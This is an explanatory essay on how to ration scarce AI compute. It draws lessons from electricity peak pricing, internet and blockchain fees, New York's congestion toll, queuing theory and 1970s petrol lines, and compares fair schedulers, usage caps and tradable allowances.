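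Suppose nine homes each need 2 kilowatts for heating and use 1 for everything else, and only 18 kilowatts are available. If every home ran only its heating, all nine would stay warm. A blackout would have to cut off three homes completely, while the other six could keep running their tumble dryers. Modern meters can instead limit each home to 2 kilowatts, which works like a usage cap and doesn't depend on income.

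Customers can also face the full price of extra use without risking ruinous bills. Suppose a household buys its usual 32 kilowatt-hours a day in advance at 10 cents each, for $3.20. If the price jumps to $9 and the household still uses 32, its bill is still $3.20. If it uses only 22, the supplier buys back the other 10 for $90, so the reward for saving is as strong as it was for Griddy's customers. The supplier has to have bought the electricity in advance too, or a price spike could bankrupt it, as happened to Griddy.

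Price ceilings are a simpler protection. *The Efficiency of Dynamic Electricity Prices* uses data from all seven American wholesale markets and estimates that hourly prices with a ceiling could capture most of the possible gain in efficiency. Time-of-use and critical-peak rates would each correct only about 10% of the gap between price and cost. A promise that nobody will pay more than on the old rate is a less effective safeguard. In Kahn-Lang and colleagues' data, such promises were associated with cuts in peak demand that were 11 percentage points smaller, probably because customers who would otherwise have paid more no longer had a reason to use less electricity.

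### What carries over to AI

Chip time, like electricity, is hard to store, so peak-load pricing suits AI too. The price gap between busy and quiet hours should be even larger than for electricity, because almost all the cost of serving a request is capacity. A chip that rents for $4 an hour uses perhaps 10 to 20 cents' worth of electricity. Requests sent at quiet hours should therefore be very cheap until enough work moves to those hours to fill the chips.

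DeepSeek's overnight discounts made its daytime price two or four times the night price, depending on the model. At those ratios, households in the Arcturus trials cut their peak use by about 5% and 10%, respectively, without technology to help them. Companies that buy tokens through an API may well respond more, because software agents can read a price and postpone a job, as a smart thermostat turns down the heating. Agents also need no notice, which would help in unexpected surges.

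People typing questions into a chat app are more like Spanish households. They want an answer immediately, and few will check prices first. Anthropic's faster metering at peak hours could move work only if subscribers knew about it. Judging by Sacramento, a better approach would be for the app to schedule long tasks for a quiet hour by default and let users ask for them sooner.

AI users also have choices that households lack, because many can switch to a smaller, cheaper model or to another provider. Demand for one provider's tokens should therefore fall much more when its price rises than household electricity use does. Some of that fall would be work moving to a rival, which relieves the shortage only if the rival has spare chips at the same hour.

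These alternatives make high peak prices less dangerous for AI users than they were in Texas, because a delayed report rarely harms anyone the way a cold house does. But an agent left working overnight could still run up a large bill if prices jumped. Customers could prevent this by setting a maximum price, and in most cases the work would wait until prices fell.

The Spanish findings on income are harder to apply to AI, because they depend on who uses electricity at which hour, and nobody has published similar data for AI. A higher price in the peak hours that Anthropic chose would fall largely on office workers in New York and London and their employers, but also on students in Mumbai, where those hours run from 5:30 to 11:30 p.m. in summer. Companies with engineers who can program their agents to wait would be best able to avoid the peak, much as Cahana and colleagues expect richer households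 to gain most from batteries and automatic controls.

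## What has congestion pricing done on the internet, on blockchains and on roads?

Roads, data networks and AI chips slow down well before they run out of capacity, and each extra user slows the rest. Electricity is different, because a household that switches on a heater doesn't weaken its neighbours' heaters, at least until the grid runs short of power. Economists call the slowdown a congestion externality because users impose it on others without being charged for it. As a result, too many people use the road or the network at busy hours.

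In Epoch AI's formula for a rack of 72 chips, each extra user adds 1.5 milliseconds to everyone's wait once a batch holds more than 869 users. An extra user in a batch of 1,738 therefore adds a total of 2.6 seconds to the other users' waits, which is as long as the new user's own wait. In a batch of 400, an extra user waits 1.07 seconds and adds a total of only 0.2 seconds to the others' waits. A congestion price would charge each user for the delay to the others, so it would be high in a full batch and low in a small one.

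### Bids and classes for internet traffic

The internet carries data in packets, which routers pass from one link to the next. When more packets arrive than a link can carry, some wait and the router drops others. *Pricing the Internet* (MacKie-Mason and Varian, 1993) proposed a "smart market" for NSFNET, the American research network that was then the internet's backbone. Each packet would carry a bid, and the router would admit the packets with the highest bids until the link was full. Every admitted packet would pay the same price, set by the bids at the cut-off. When the link had room for every packet, the price would be zero.

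*Paris Metro Pricing for the Internet* (Odlyzko, 1999) proposed dividing a network into channels that treat packets identically and differ only in price. The idea came from the Paris Metro, which used to run first-class and second-class carriages with the same seats. First class cost more, so fewer people chose it and it was less crowded. The network operator would not have to guarantee any quality. If too many people bought the expensive channel, it would fill up and some of them would go back to the cheaper one.

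An AI provider could copy this by running the same model on two sets of chips at different prices, but keeping the higher-priced set less crowded would be expensive. On Epoch AI's rack, cutting the batch from 869 users to 100 makes each reply 42% faster but reduces total output to a sixth, so the provider would have to charge six times as much per token to earn the same. A few customers would still find the extra speed worth that price, and the provider would not have to promise a speed it might not deliver.

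### Why the internet kept flat rates

Neither proposal caught on. A smart market would have required every network along a packet's route to run auctions and settle bills for packets worth a tiny fraction of a cent each. Links were also getting cheaper quickly, so adding capacity was often easier than rationing it. Most customers paid a flat monthly fee based on the size of their connection rather than their usage, as Odlyzko describes in *The history of communications and its implications for the Internet*.

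Odlyzko's explanation is that people like simple prices, and that prices for mail, telegraph and telephone service became simpler as each got cheaper and people used it more. A flat rate protects customers from surprise bills and saves them from deciding whether each call or page is worth the money. Many will pay more for a flat rate than they would for metered service.

This preference for flat rates can create a shortage. In December 1996 the American online service AOL replaced its hourly charges with a flat monthly fee. Customers stayed online much longer, and for weeks many of them got a busy signal when they tried to connect. The engineer Pravin Varaiya argued in 1999 that flat rates encourage waste and force other customers to subsidise the 20% of users who account for 80% of the traffic. By those figures, the average heavy user consumes 16 times as much as the average light user for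 the same fee.

Whether a flat rate is worthwhile depends on how much a user could waste. In the earlier example, a chat subscriber who used 600,000 tokens a month cost the provider 12 cents. Even if every reply were worthless, most people would gladly pay that much to avoid tracking their usage. The subscriber whose agents cost $80 a month could waste hundreds of times as much. Odlyzko's argument therefore fits chat apps much better than coding agents.

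The objection about billing costs is also weaker for AI. The largest internet packets are perhaps 40 times the size of the smallest, and all of them cost very little to send. A short AI reply may cost a provider a fiftieth of a cent, while a long agent session costs dollars, so metering can pay for itself. AI providers already bill API customers by the token, whereas no internet company ever billed ordinary households by the packet.

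### Three kinds of trial

The Internet Demand Experiment (INDEX) tested metered service at the University of California, Berkeley, in the late 1990s. About 70 staff, faculty members and students could choose among several qualities of internet access, each with its own price. *Demand for different qualities of service for Internet access*, a review of the first four experiments, found that usage responded to prices, though much more for some participants than for others. *Providing Internet Access*, another report from the project, concluded that flat rates were very inefficient and held back the spread of broadband. Yet participants preferred a pricing scheme with a flat-rate element. People at a university that was studying internet prices were probably also more patient with metered pricing than most customers would be.

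By 2012 the two largest American mobile companies were charging for data by the amount used. Ha, Sen and colleagues (2012), in *TUBE*, pointed out that this doesn't solve the problem of peaks, because a company must still build enough capacity for the busiest hour. They tested time-of-day prices on 50 people with iPhones or iPads. An app showed the prices, and users could choose when to use data themselves or switch on an "autopilot" that scheduled their downloads. According to a summary of the project on Grantome, a database of research grants, the researchers set each day's prices 24 hours ahead. The summary gives the example of $15 per gigabyte by day and $10 by night.

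Ha and colleagues reported that demand became more even and that users could save money by choosing when to go online. Fifty users are too few to show how a whole network would behave, because they can't create a new peak by all moving to the same cheap hour. But the autopilot, like a smart thermostat, closely resembles an AI agent.

Far more evidence comes from home broadband plans with data allowances. A subscriber who stays within the allowance pays nothing extra, but using data early in the month makes it more likely that the allowance will run out later. If extra data costs 20 cents per gigabyte, using another gigabyte today costs an average of 10 cents for a subscriber with a 50% chance of running over, and 1 cent for a subscriber with a 5% chance. In a 2016 study, Nevo, Turner and Williams found that subscribers respond to changes in this expected cost. In a 2013 draft, they estimated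 that charging for use removes traffic people care little about and raises total welfare, but may leave consumers worse off, depending on the alternative.

Two other studies found that usage pricing mostly affects the heaviest users. *Usage-Based Pricing of Residential Broadband*, by Malone, Turner and Williams, showed with data on more than 75,000 subscribers that usage charges cut use and limited its growth among the most extreme subscribers. *Does Pricing of Internet Usage Steer Consumers or Meter Usage?* reports an internet provider's experiment in which households paid more, because some paid for extra data and others moved to bigger plans to avoid those charges.

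Weekly caps on AI subscriptions probably work similarly. They discourage requests that subscribers care little about, and heavy users respond by buying credits or a larger plan. But a subscriber with plenty of allowance left on the last day of the week has no reason to avoid peak hours.

### Ethereum's fee rule

Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many computers maintain. In 2021 it added a new block of transactions about every 13 seconds, and space in each block was limited. Until that August, users bid for space and paid what they had bid. They had to guess what others would offer, and often overpaid.

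Ethereum measures the computing work in each transaction in units called gas. A simple transfer uses 21,000 and creating a small program on the blockchain 53,000. Under the rule that took effect on 5 August 2021, every transaction pays a base fee per unit of gas. Blocks can hold up to 30 million units, but the target is 15 million, and the base fee changes after each block according to the formula

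next base fee = base fee × (1 + ⅛ × (gas used − target) / target)

Ethereum's fee rises by 12.5% after a full block and falls by 12.5% after an empty one. Fees are measured in gwei, or billionths of an ether, the network's currency.

| Block | Gas used, millions | Base fee, gwei | Change for the next block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 40.0 | +12.5% |
| 2 | 22.5 | 45.0 | +6.25% |
| 3 | 7.5 | 47.8 | −6.25% |
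| 4 | – | 44.8 | – |

Users add a tip for the miner, the operator who assembles the block, and set a maximum for the total. A user with a maximum of 60 gwei and a tip of 2 pays 47 in block 2, where the base fee is 45. If the base fee were 59, the miner would get a tip of 1, and if it were above 60, the transaction would wait. The network destroys the base fee, so miners gain nothing directly from a high one.

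Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Analysis of EIP-1559*, compared transactions from the weeks before and after Ethereum adopted EIP-1559. The typical block's median wait fell from 16.9 to 10.4 seconds, which could have been because bidding was easier or because blocks could now expand to absorb a surge. Fees hardly moved at first, then began to rise about two weeks later for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. Users who adopted the new way of bidding paid a median of 45 gwei, compared with 54 for those who kept the old one, though the early adopters were probably more sophisticated.

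A better pricing rule doesn't create more space, so low-value transactions still had to wait or leave when demand rose. Small payments were affected most, because the fee depends on the computing work and not on the amount sent. The base fee moved mostly between 30 and 200 gwei in the weeks after the change. If an ether is worth $3,000, that is $1.89 to $12.60 for a simple transfer. The higher fee would be 63% of a $20 payment but 0.06% of a $20,000 payment. Many small users later moved to cheaper networks that bundle transactions before recording them on Ethereum.

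A similar price rise would do less harm to people who ask an AI model short questions. If output costs $10 per million tokens, a 1,000-token reply costs 1 cent, and the same rise would take it to about 7 cents. Few people would notice that for an hour, but over a month someone who asks 20 questions a day would pay $40 instead of $6.

Like AI providers, Ethereum has had to handle requests that need very different amounts of computation. Gas counts each operation separately, whereas a token count ignores how much chip time each token takes. An AI provider could define a similar unit based on chip time and let its price follow the load. Ethereum users also limit the gas a transaction may use, since they often can't know the amount in advance, and get back what they don't use. A limit on the length of a model's reply similarly limits the computation a request can use.

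Other parts of the rule would need to change. Ethereum keeps its blocks half empty on average so that they can absorb surges, and a provider that did this with its chips would double its costs. If the target were 90% of capacity, full chips would be 11% above it, so the formula would raise the price by 1.4% at each step. The price would take about 50 steps to double, compared with six on Ethereum. A provider would need to raise its price faster than the formula does, and might then raise it too far.

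Anyone can check how full an Ethereum block is and calculate the next base fee, which Ethereum destroys once it is paid. An AI provider's customers would have to trust its figures, as Amazon's spot customers did, and the provider would keep the money.

### New York's congestion charge

Since 5 January 2025, New York has charged most drivers $9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street between 5 a.m. and 9 p.m. on weekdays and during shorter peak hours at weekends. At other times the toll is $2.25. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which runs the city's subways and buses, reported in *Less Traffic, Better Transit* (2026) that 27 million fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year, a fall of 11%.

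Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026), in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, used Google Maps data to compare New York with a weighted mix of other large American cities. They estimate that the toll raised speeds in the zone by 11%. The gain fell from 15% in the first four months to 10% after that, probably because some drivers returned once they learned that the roads were faster.

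Other measures are less impressive. Adam Schmidt of the Citizens Budget Commission, a local research group, showed in the Transportation Research Board webinar *New York City Congestion Pricing* (2026) that the average speed of ride-hailing and taxi trips inside the zone rose only from 8.45 to 8.50 miles per hour between 2024 and 2025. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) reports that the city's yellow-taxi measure has fallen. These simple comparisons over time also reflect everything else that changed. But they would be fully consistent with the 11% estimate only if speeds would have dropped by about 9% in a single year without the toll. That seems a lot, so the gain for taxi passengers was probably smaller than 11%.

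When a road is nearly full, removing a few cars can make traffic move much faster. Queues for computers behave similarly. In the simplest textbook queue, requests to a server that is busy 95% of the time wait 19 times as long as it takes to process one. With 10% fewer requests, the wait falls to 5.9 times the processing time. AI chips handle many requests at once, so the numbers would differ, but a provider may still be able to shorten waits a lot by moving a small share of its traffic out of peak hours.

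Most of the benefit went to people who didn't pay the toll, because so many trips are entirely outside the zone. Those trips sped up by 0.4% to 1.9%, while trips into the zone became 3.7% faster and trips out of it 6.2% faster. A driver whose trips in and out each took 36 minutes before the toll now saves about 3.4 minutes a day for $9, which is worth paying only for someone who values time at about $159 an hour or more. Cook and colleagues gave a similar figure, $153, in an earlier version of their paper, and estimated that drivers as a whole gained at least $14.3 million a week.

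### Drivers by income

The first version of *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (Cook et al., 2025) found that trips into the zone became 8–9% faster from neighbourhoods at every income level. A later draft, which the Public Policy Institute (2025) summarised, found that if anything the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods gained the most speed. But the toll takes a much larger share of a low income than of a high one. The table uses the typical household incomes in the later draft, $44,500 in the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods and $182,000 in the richest, and assumes 21 trips a month. Low-income drivers who register pay half price after their first ten trips each month.

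| Driver | Tolls per year | Share of household income |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth, full price | $2,268 | 5.1% |
| Poorest fifth, with discount | $1,674 | 3.8% |
| Richest fifth | $2,268 | 1.2% |

Some people from poorer neighbourhoods seem to have stopped coming to Manhattan because of congestion pricing. Joseph, Gibbs and colleagues (2026), in *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities*, used mobile phone data and found no significant change in total visits, but visits from the poorest quarter of neighbourhoods fell by 4.3% while visits from the richer half did not change. When they chose their comparison areas by distance instead of by where people travel, total visits appeared to fall by 6.5%, so the results depend heavily on the method. After an earlier fee on ride-hailing in Manhattan, rides also fell sharply in lower-income areas and hardly at all in richer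 ones, according to NYU Tandon's *NYC's ride-hailing fee failed to ease Manhattan traffic*.

The toll raised $578 million in 2025, and the revenue backs $15 billion of transit projects, including new railcars and signals. These projects help subway riders, probably including most poor New Yorkers who work in the zone, but they take years to complete, and drivers have paid the toll since the first day. If an AI provider spent its revenue from peak prices on chips, its users would also wait to benefit, whereas sharing the revenue among them would benefit them immediately.

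Support for congestion charges tends to grow after they begin. In Stockholm, 36% of residents supported a congestion charge before it began and 66% did a year later. Users who object to peak prices for AI might also change their minds if the service became noticeably faster, but unlike Stockholm's drivers, they could switch to a competitor.

### Charging by the trip or by the minute

New York's toll changes at fixed times, and drivers time their trips around the changes. Schmidt's data show spikes in entries just before 5 a.m. and at 9 p.m., and both have persisted. An AI provider with a fixed peak period should expect similar spikes, especially from agents that can start a job at the exact second the price changes. Several small price steps, or slightly different start times for different customers, would spread the work out.

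Drivers also pay once a day, however long they drive in the zone. Ostrovsky and Yang (2025) argue that the scheme is unfair and rather ineffective because it falls mostly on private drivers, a minority of the traffic. Taxi passengers pay 75 cents a trip and ride-hailing passengers $1.50, on top of an older surcharge. The policy analyst Charles Komanoff would replace both surcharges with a charge for each minute in the zone, 15 cents for taxis and 30 cents for ride-hailing cars. A five-minute ride-hailing trip would then cost $1.50 and a half-hour one $9, compared with $4.25 for either today. In Komanoff's traffic model, this raises the same revenue but increases the toll's improvement in traffic speed from 4.3% to 6.4%.

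A peak surcharge on each AI request would have the same weakness as New York's charge on each trip and the old Copilot billing that GitHub dropped, because it would not vary with how much capacity the request uses. Charging by the token is closer to charging by the mile, since it reflects the length of a request but not how long it occupies the chips. For the price to reflect the delay a request causes others in a busy hour, a provider would have to charge for chip time.

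## Whom do queues and equal limits help, and what do they waste?

A provider that answers requests in order of arrival, or gives every user the same limit, rations compute without a price, which can waste value much as traffic does. Before New York introduced its congestion toll, drivers lost time in traffic, and that lost time benefited nobody. The toll raises money for new trains and signals.

### Waiting as a price

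*A Theory of Rationing by Waiting* (Barzel, 1974) treats the wait in a queue as a kind of price. When a good is free and scarce, people arrive earlier and earlier to get it, until the last person willing to join gains nothing from it. Clemson University's lecture notes on the theory, *Queuing Lines and Lists*, give the wait as P/w hours, where P is the clearing price and w is what an hour is worth to the people waiting. If a good would sell for $10 and people value an hour at $20, they wait half an hour.

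In the earlier example, a provider could serve three of five requests, worth 10, 6, 4, 2 and 1 cents to their senders. If it charges nothing and each sender would pay a cent to avoid a second of waiting, the sender of the 2-cent request would wait up to two seconds. The senders of the three most valuable requests must therefore wait slightly longer to be served. They receive 20 cents of value but lose about 6 cents' worth of time, for a net gain of about 14 cents. At a price of just over 2 cents, they would give up the same amount, but the provider would receive it. Picking three requests at random would deliver 13.8 cents on average, so waiting uses up nearly all the gain from serving the most valuable requests.

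Queues look better when poorer people's time is worth less in dollars. For example, among the four users who wanted two slots, an hour might be worth four times as much in dollars to A and B, who are rich, as to C and D.

| User | Value of a slot | Value of an hour | Longest wait worth joining for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (rich) | $40 | $80 | 30 minutes |
| B (rich) | $100 | $80 | 75 minutes |
| C (poor) | $30 | $20 | 90 minutes |
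| D (poor) | $10 | $20 | 30 minutes |

The wait settles just above half an hour, and B and C get the slots. They are the pair with the largest total benefit when a dollar is worth four times as much to the poor, and the provider didn't need to know anyone's income. But the wait costs B $40 and C $10, which cuts the total benefit from 220 to 140. That is no better than selling to the highest bidders, and slightly worse than a free lottery.

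Queues also do not always favour the poor. If a person with twice another's income values an hour twice as highly but would pay three times as much for the good, the richer person will wait longer. The Clemson notes show that this happens when demand responds more strongly to income than to price. *Allocation of goods through non-price mechanisms* (Alderman, 1987) found that waiting times reduced demand about as much as comparable price changes would, but did not necessarily direct scarce goods to the poor.

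Suen (1989) argued in *Rationing and Rent Dissipation in the Presence of Heterogeneous Individuals* that queues can also waste less when people value their time differently. Suppose four people would each pay $20 for one of two places. If an hour is worth $20 to all of them, the winners wait an hour and gain nothing. If an hour is worth only $10 to two of them, those two wait an hour and gain $10 each. Suen also found that allowing resale may not help. If plenty of people whose time is worth $10 an hour could queue and sell their places for $20, the wait would grow to two hours and the gain would disappear.

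### Joining a queue that is already too long

Naor's *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls* (1969) showed that people join queues too readily even when they can see how long the queue is. They weigh the value of being served against their own wait, but ignore the delay they cause to people who arrive later.

In one of Naor's cases, customers arrive at random at the same average rate as the server can handle them, and being served is worth five times what a customer loses by waiting through one average service. A newcomer gains or breaks even by joining when four or fewer people are already there, so up to five can be in the system at once. The table compares this limit of five with stricter limits and gives the gain in units of what one customer loses by waiting through one average service.

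| Most people allowed in the system | Share of arrivals served | Average number in the system | Net gain per service time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 67% | 1.0 | 2.33 |
| 3 | 75% | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.0 | 2.00 |
| 5 (people decide for themselves) | 83% | 2.5 | 1.67 |

A limit of two raises the total gain by 40%, although it turns away a third of the arrivals and leaves the server idle a third of the time. An entry fee worth between two and three service times of waiting would have the same effect and raise money. However, a collector who cared only about revenue would often set the fee too high, and too few people would join.

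An AI service that answers "busy, try later" may help its users, at least if they can turn to another model. Naor warned that a limit on queue length would need careful explanation because it seems to contradict common sense.

*Regulating an observable M/M/1 queue* (Haviv and Oz, 2015) reviews some other ways to shorten queues without charging. Refael Hassin showed in 1985 that serving the newest arrival first makes people give up at the right point, because the person at the back delays no one by staying. Software could defeat this rule by cancelling a request and resending it.

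### Petrol queues in the 1970s

American price controls held petrol below its market price during the oil shocks of 1973–74 and 1979, and drivers queued for it. *The Welfare Cost of Rationing-By-Queuing Across Markets* (Frech and Lee, 1987) estimated what the queues cost them. According to *Oil, Automobiles, and the U.S. Economy* (Ramey and Vine, 2010), Frech and Lee used traffic data from urban and rural California and an estimate of how strongly drivers respond to price. Their method attributes any fall in driving that the pump price can't explain to the cost of waiting. If a 10% price rise normally cuts driving by 2%, and driving falls by 10%, drivers are behaving as if the price had risen by 50%.

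Waiting, by this method, added between 13% and 84% to the price of a gallon from December 1973 to March 1974, and between 6% and 33% from May to July 1979. The estimates rest on one state's traffic and a single measure of how drivers respond, so the range matters more than any one figure. City and country drivers also faced different waits in the same month, but later accounts of the paper disagree about which group waited longer.

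The technical report *Market behavior under partial price controls* explains that petrol price controls in 1979 and 1980 applied to individual companies, so neighbouring stations could charge different prices. In the spring of 1980, Californian drivers could queue at a station with a price ceiling or pay more nearby without waiting. From the choices of 170 drivers, Robert Deacon and Jon Sonstelie estimated in a 1985 paper that people valued an hour of waiting at about 78% of their hourly wage (summarised in Plausibly Exogenous' *Value of Time*, 2024).

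Suppose a full tank costs $3 less at the station with the queue. At that valuation of time, someone who earns $10 an hour would wait up to 23 minutes for it, and someone who earns $30 would wait less than 8. So cheaper petrol with a queue should attract poorer drivers, as long as everyone buys the same amount. But a driver with a tank twice as large saves $6 for the same wait.

Drivers did respond by buying more at each visit. Deacon and Sonstelie (1989) estimated in *The Welfare Costs of Rationing by Waiting* that for every dollar price controls saved drivers at the pump, the queues and larger purchases together took $1.16 in time and trouble. On average, drivers would have been better off paying the market price.

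Some people paid others to wait in the gas lines of the 1970s. National Review's *Forgetting the 1970s Gas Lines, at Our Peril* (2022), an opinion piece against price controls, cites energy historian Robert Bradley Jr.'s memory of Houston newspaper advertisements for "gas jockeys" who would sit in the queue for a wage.

Price controls also sent petrol to the wrong places. The national shortfall in February 1974 was only about 9%, but more than 90% of the stations sampled in Connecticut and Massachusetts were rationing fuel or had run out, while Idaho, Utah and three other states reported no problems. *Chaos and Misallocation under Price Controls* (Albrecht, Tabarrok and Whitmeyer, 2026) attributes this to the lack of price differences between markets. A supplier that gets the same price everywhere fills the market that is cheapest to reach, then the next cheapest, until the petrol runs out.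 Because prices can't rise in the markets left short, suppliers have no incentive to redirect petrol to them.

Suppose ten identical cities each want 50 tankers of gasoline at the controlled price. The first missing tanker does a city little harm and each further one does steadily more, so the loss grows with the square of the shortage. If 50 tankers are missing and each city goes short by 5, the loss might be 2.5 per city, or 25 in total. If one city goes short by all 50, the loss is 250. The shortage makes a loss of 25 unavoidable, so the uneven split adds 225, or nine times as much. Albrecht and colleagues estimate that the extra loss in 1973–74 was between one and nine times the unavoidable loss. The range is wide because nobody observed what drivers in the states with the worst shortages would have paid.

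An AI provider that sells at one fixed price through its own app, its API and a cloud partner could make the same mistake, because it can't tell from the price which group is most short of capacity.

Queues can also form without price controls. Hofmann and Reinmuth note that when people rush to buy something they fear will run out, prices often adjust slowly, so buyers wait in line or sellers serve whoever comes first. Perhaps sellers don't want to look greedy, like a shop that raises the price of snow shovels after a storm. But drivers may dislike queues for petrol more than high prices. Ramey and Vine cite a CNN poll from June 2008, when petrol was unusually expensive, in which people worried more about long lines than about the price.

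### When software does the waiting

A person in a petrol queue loses time they could have spent on something else, whereas a user whose AI agent is waiting for a chip can do other work or sleep. Queuing for compute therefore wastes much less time, but it also no longer separates people who care a lot about getting compute from those who care little.

Economists have a separate model for waiting lists, such as those for surgery, in which people don't stand in line. The Clemson notes give it as

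V × e^(−gt) − c

where V is the value of immediate service, g the rate at which that value fades, t the wait in hours and c the cost of joining. People join if the result is positive. The table assumes that joining costs 1 cent, about what it might take to send a request and check on it later.

| Job | Value now | g | Value after 10 hours | Longest wait worth joining for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a broken website | $10 | 0.5 | $0.07 | 14 hours |
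| A weekly report | $10 | 0.02 | $8.19 | 345 hours |
| Idle curiosity | $1 | 0.02 | $0.82 | 230 hours |

With a ten-hour wait, all three jobs join the queue. The urgent one has lost almost all its value by the time it runs, and the least valuable one takes a place just as the report does. If the wait were longer, the urgent job would be the first to drop out, so for work like this a queue favors jobs that can wait.

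One user can also send thousands of requests. Suppose a provider can answer 100 requests a minute, and ten users send 10 each. If an eleventh user's agents send another 900, and the provider picks requests regardless of sender, it answers one in ten. The original users get one answer each and the eleventh gets 90. If the original ten respond by sending every request ten times, they get about five answers each, but roughly a fifth of those are duplicates that still use chip time.

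Settlers in the Oklahoma land rushes spent some of the land's value on getting there first. In *Rationing by racing and the Oklahoma land rushes*, Allen and Leonard (2019) used data on more than 73,000 homestead claims and found that people raced faster where the land was better or racing was cheaper. Companies competing for free or underpriced tokens would similarly spend some of the tokens' value on programs that send requests the moment a limit resets.

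### Serving whoever has received least

The simplest defence is a limit for each user. Many services use a token bucket, an allowance that refills at a steady rate up to a maximum. A language model service can count this allowance in the tokens the model processes. If a bucket holds 60,000 tokens and refills at 1,000 a second, a user who has been away long enough to fill it can use 60,000 at once and then 1,000 a second. No user can use more than 660,000 over ten minutes.

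A bucket allows short bursts and stops one user from swamping the rest. But at night, when demand is low, it holds back a user whose requests would delay nobody. At the peak it may not prevent a shortage, because a provider normally sets limits that add up to more than its capacity and relies on most users being inactive.

Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, proposed the Virtual Token Counter, which keeps a running total of the service each user has received and always takes the next request from the waiting user with the lowest total. The scheduler updates a user's total as the chips produce each token, so it doesn't need to know in advance how long a reply will be. The method also adjusts to the load, so a user can have all the chips when no one else has requests waiting.

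Suppose A's agents queue 600 requests, each taking the chips one second. A minute later B asks one question. If the chips serve requests in order of arrival, B waits nine minutes. With the counter, B goes next, and A's remaining requests each finish a second later than they would have.

When a user returns after a break, the scheduler raises their total to about the level of the others, so nobody can save up priority by staying away. Otherwise, if A's total were 50,000 tokens and B returned from a holiday with a total of 10,000, B would monopolise the chips for the next 40,000 tokens. Sheng and colleagues proved that the gap in service between two users who both always have requests waiting stays below a fixed limit, however long they compete.

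Switching between users wastes compute because the chips reuse less of the text they have already processed. Serving requests purely by bid caused the same problem in the auction experiments. *Locality-aware Fair Scheduling in LLM Serving* (Cao et al., 2025) describes a scheduler that gives each user a quota of service and picks whichever request reuses the most stored text, as long as its sender has quota left. In its best test, the system processed 2.87 times as much as the Virtual Token Counter while keeping a guarantee of fairness. Traffic with little shared text would gain much less.

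Giving users equal tokens also doesn't give them equal chip time, since very long prompts can take forty times as much chip time per token. Sheng and colleagues' method can use other measures of service, so a provider could count each user's chip time instead of tokens. But no scheduler of this kind accounts for the value of a request, so when everyone is active, a hospital's question gets the same share as a hobbyist's.

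### Spare allowances

Suppose two subscribers each have 100 units a week. A needs 60 and B needs 140, so A leaves 40 units unused while B runs out. If the chips would otherwise stand idle, a scheduler like Sheng's could let B use them. If capacity is tight and the provider has set it aside for A, there are two more possibilities.

A could sell the 40 units to B. If B values them at 5 cents each and they trade at 2 cents, A gains 80 cents and B gains $1.20. A might then skip some of its least useful requests to sell more units. Tradable allowances work much like a sale in which everyone shares the revenue. In the four-user example, suppose each user gets a claim to half a slot. A and B each buy another half from one of the other two users for $15, and all four end up as they did when the provider sold the slots at $30 and divided the proceeds. The total benefit is again 230, but the provider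 never handles the money.

Alternatively, A could save the 40 units for a week when A needs 140. Saving suits people whose needs vary from week to week, but the provider cannot store the unused chip time. If 1,000 subscribers each save 40 units and spend them all in the same busy week, the provider must supply 40,000 units on top of its normal load. It could limit this by letting saved units expire, or by accepting them only in quiet hours.

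Providers have a strong reason to forbid subscribers from selling their unused allowance. Suppose a $20 plan includes an allowance that would cost $50 to serve in full, and the average subscriber uses a quarter of it. The provider spends $12.50 per subscriber on average. If resale were allowed, nearly all the allowance would be used, and the provider would lose nearly $30 on each plan. It would have to cut the allowance by about 60% to break even. Light users would gain from selling their spare units, while heavy users would lose some of the subsidy they now receive from light users.

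People may also sell their places in line less often than economists expect, at least when they meet in person. *A Market for Time* (2003) describes a field experiment in which strangers offered randomly chosen people in queues up to $10 to let them cut in. Most people agreed, and higher offers made them more likely to, but only a small minority took the money. Software agents trading allowances on a website would probably accept payment more often.

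### Several accounts and shared accounts

Equal limits apply to accounts, and a person can open more than one. If a free plan allows 50 requests a month, someone with 20 email addresses can make 1,000. Fair schedulers have the same weakness. A heavy user competing with nine others gets a tenth of the chips, but with ten accounts that user gets 10 of 19 shares, or 53%.

Allowing trade would make this worse, because a person with no use for AI could then earn money by opening thousands of accounts and selling the units each one receives. Without trade, only people who want more tokens have a reason to open extra accounts.

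Any rule that favours small accounts rewards people who can pose as several small customers. Paid plans are less vulnerable to this because each extra account costs money. Five $20 subscriptions, for example, gain a user nothing over a $100 plan with five times the allowance. If each account's share of chips were strictly proportional to what it paid, users would have no incentive to split into several accounts. But this would give up on equality, since a customer who paid ten times as much would get ten times the share.

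To keep shares equal, a provider has to know who its users are. Requiring a phone number or payment card makes extra accounts harder, but not impossible, to open, and requiring a government identity document makes them harder still. Each check also shuts out some of the people equal shares are meant to help, such as those without a bank card or the right papers, and others will not want to give an AI company a copy of their passport.

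Two people who each need half an allowance can share one subscription, which amounts to trading without the provider's permission. A request uses the same compute whoever sends it, so the harm is mostly to the provider's revenue. A reseller who pools hundreds of accounts does more damage, because the pool can run at its limit all day.

### The best case for caps

A cap protects many light users from a few heavy ones without asking anyone to bid. Suppose 80 of a provider's 100 users want 10 units each and the other 20 want 160 each, for a total of 4,000 units, but the provider has only 3,000. If it turned away requests at random, everyone would lose a quarter of their use. With a cap of 110 units per user, the 80 light users lose nothing and the 20 heavy ones lose 31%. The real spread of demand among AI subscribers isn't public, but Anthropic's estimate that about 7% of users would hit its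 tighter session limits in March suggests that a cap can reduce peak demand without affecting most users.

The case of the ten cities supports spreading a shortage evenly among similar users. If each extra request is worth less than the one before, cutting ten people's requests by a tenth does far less harm than cutting off one person entirely. A first-come queue can instead serve some people in full and turn others away.

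Caps also make costs predictable. A subscriber can leave an agent running overnight without risking a bill like the ones Griddy's customers received, and the provider can calculate the most it might have to serve. Users get the full benefit only if the provider publishes the cap and keeps to it. Users also don't need to work out what each request is worth, which many electricity customers failed to do even when it would have saved them money.

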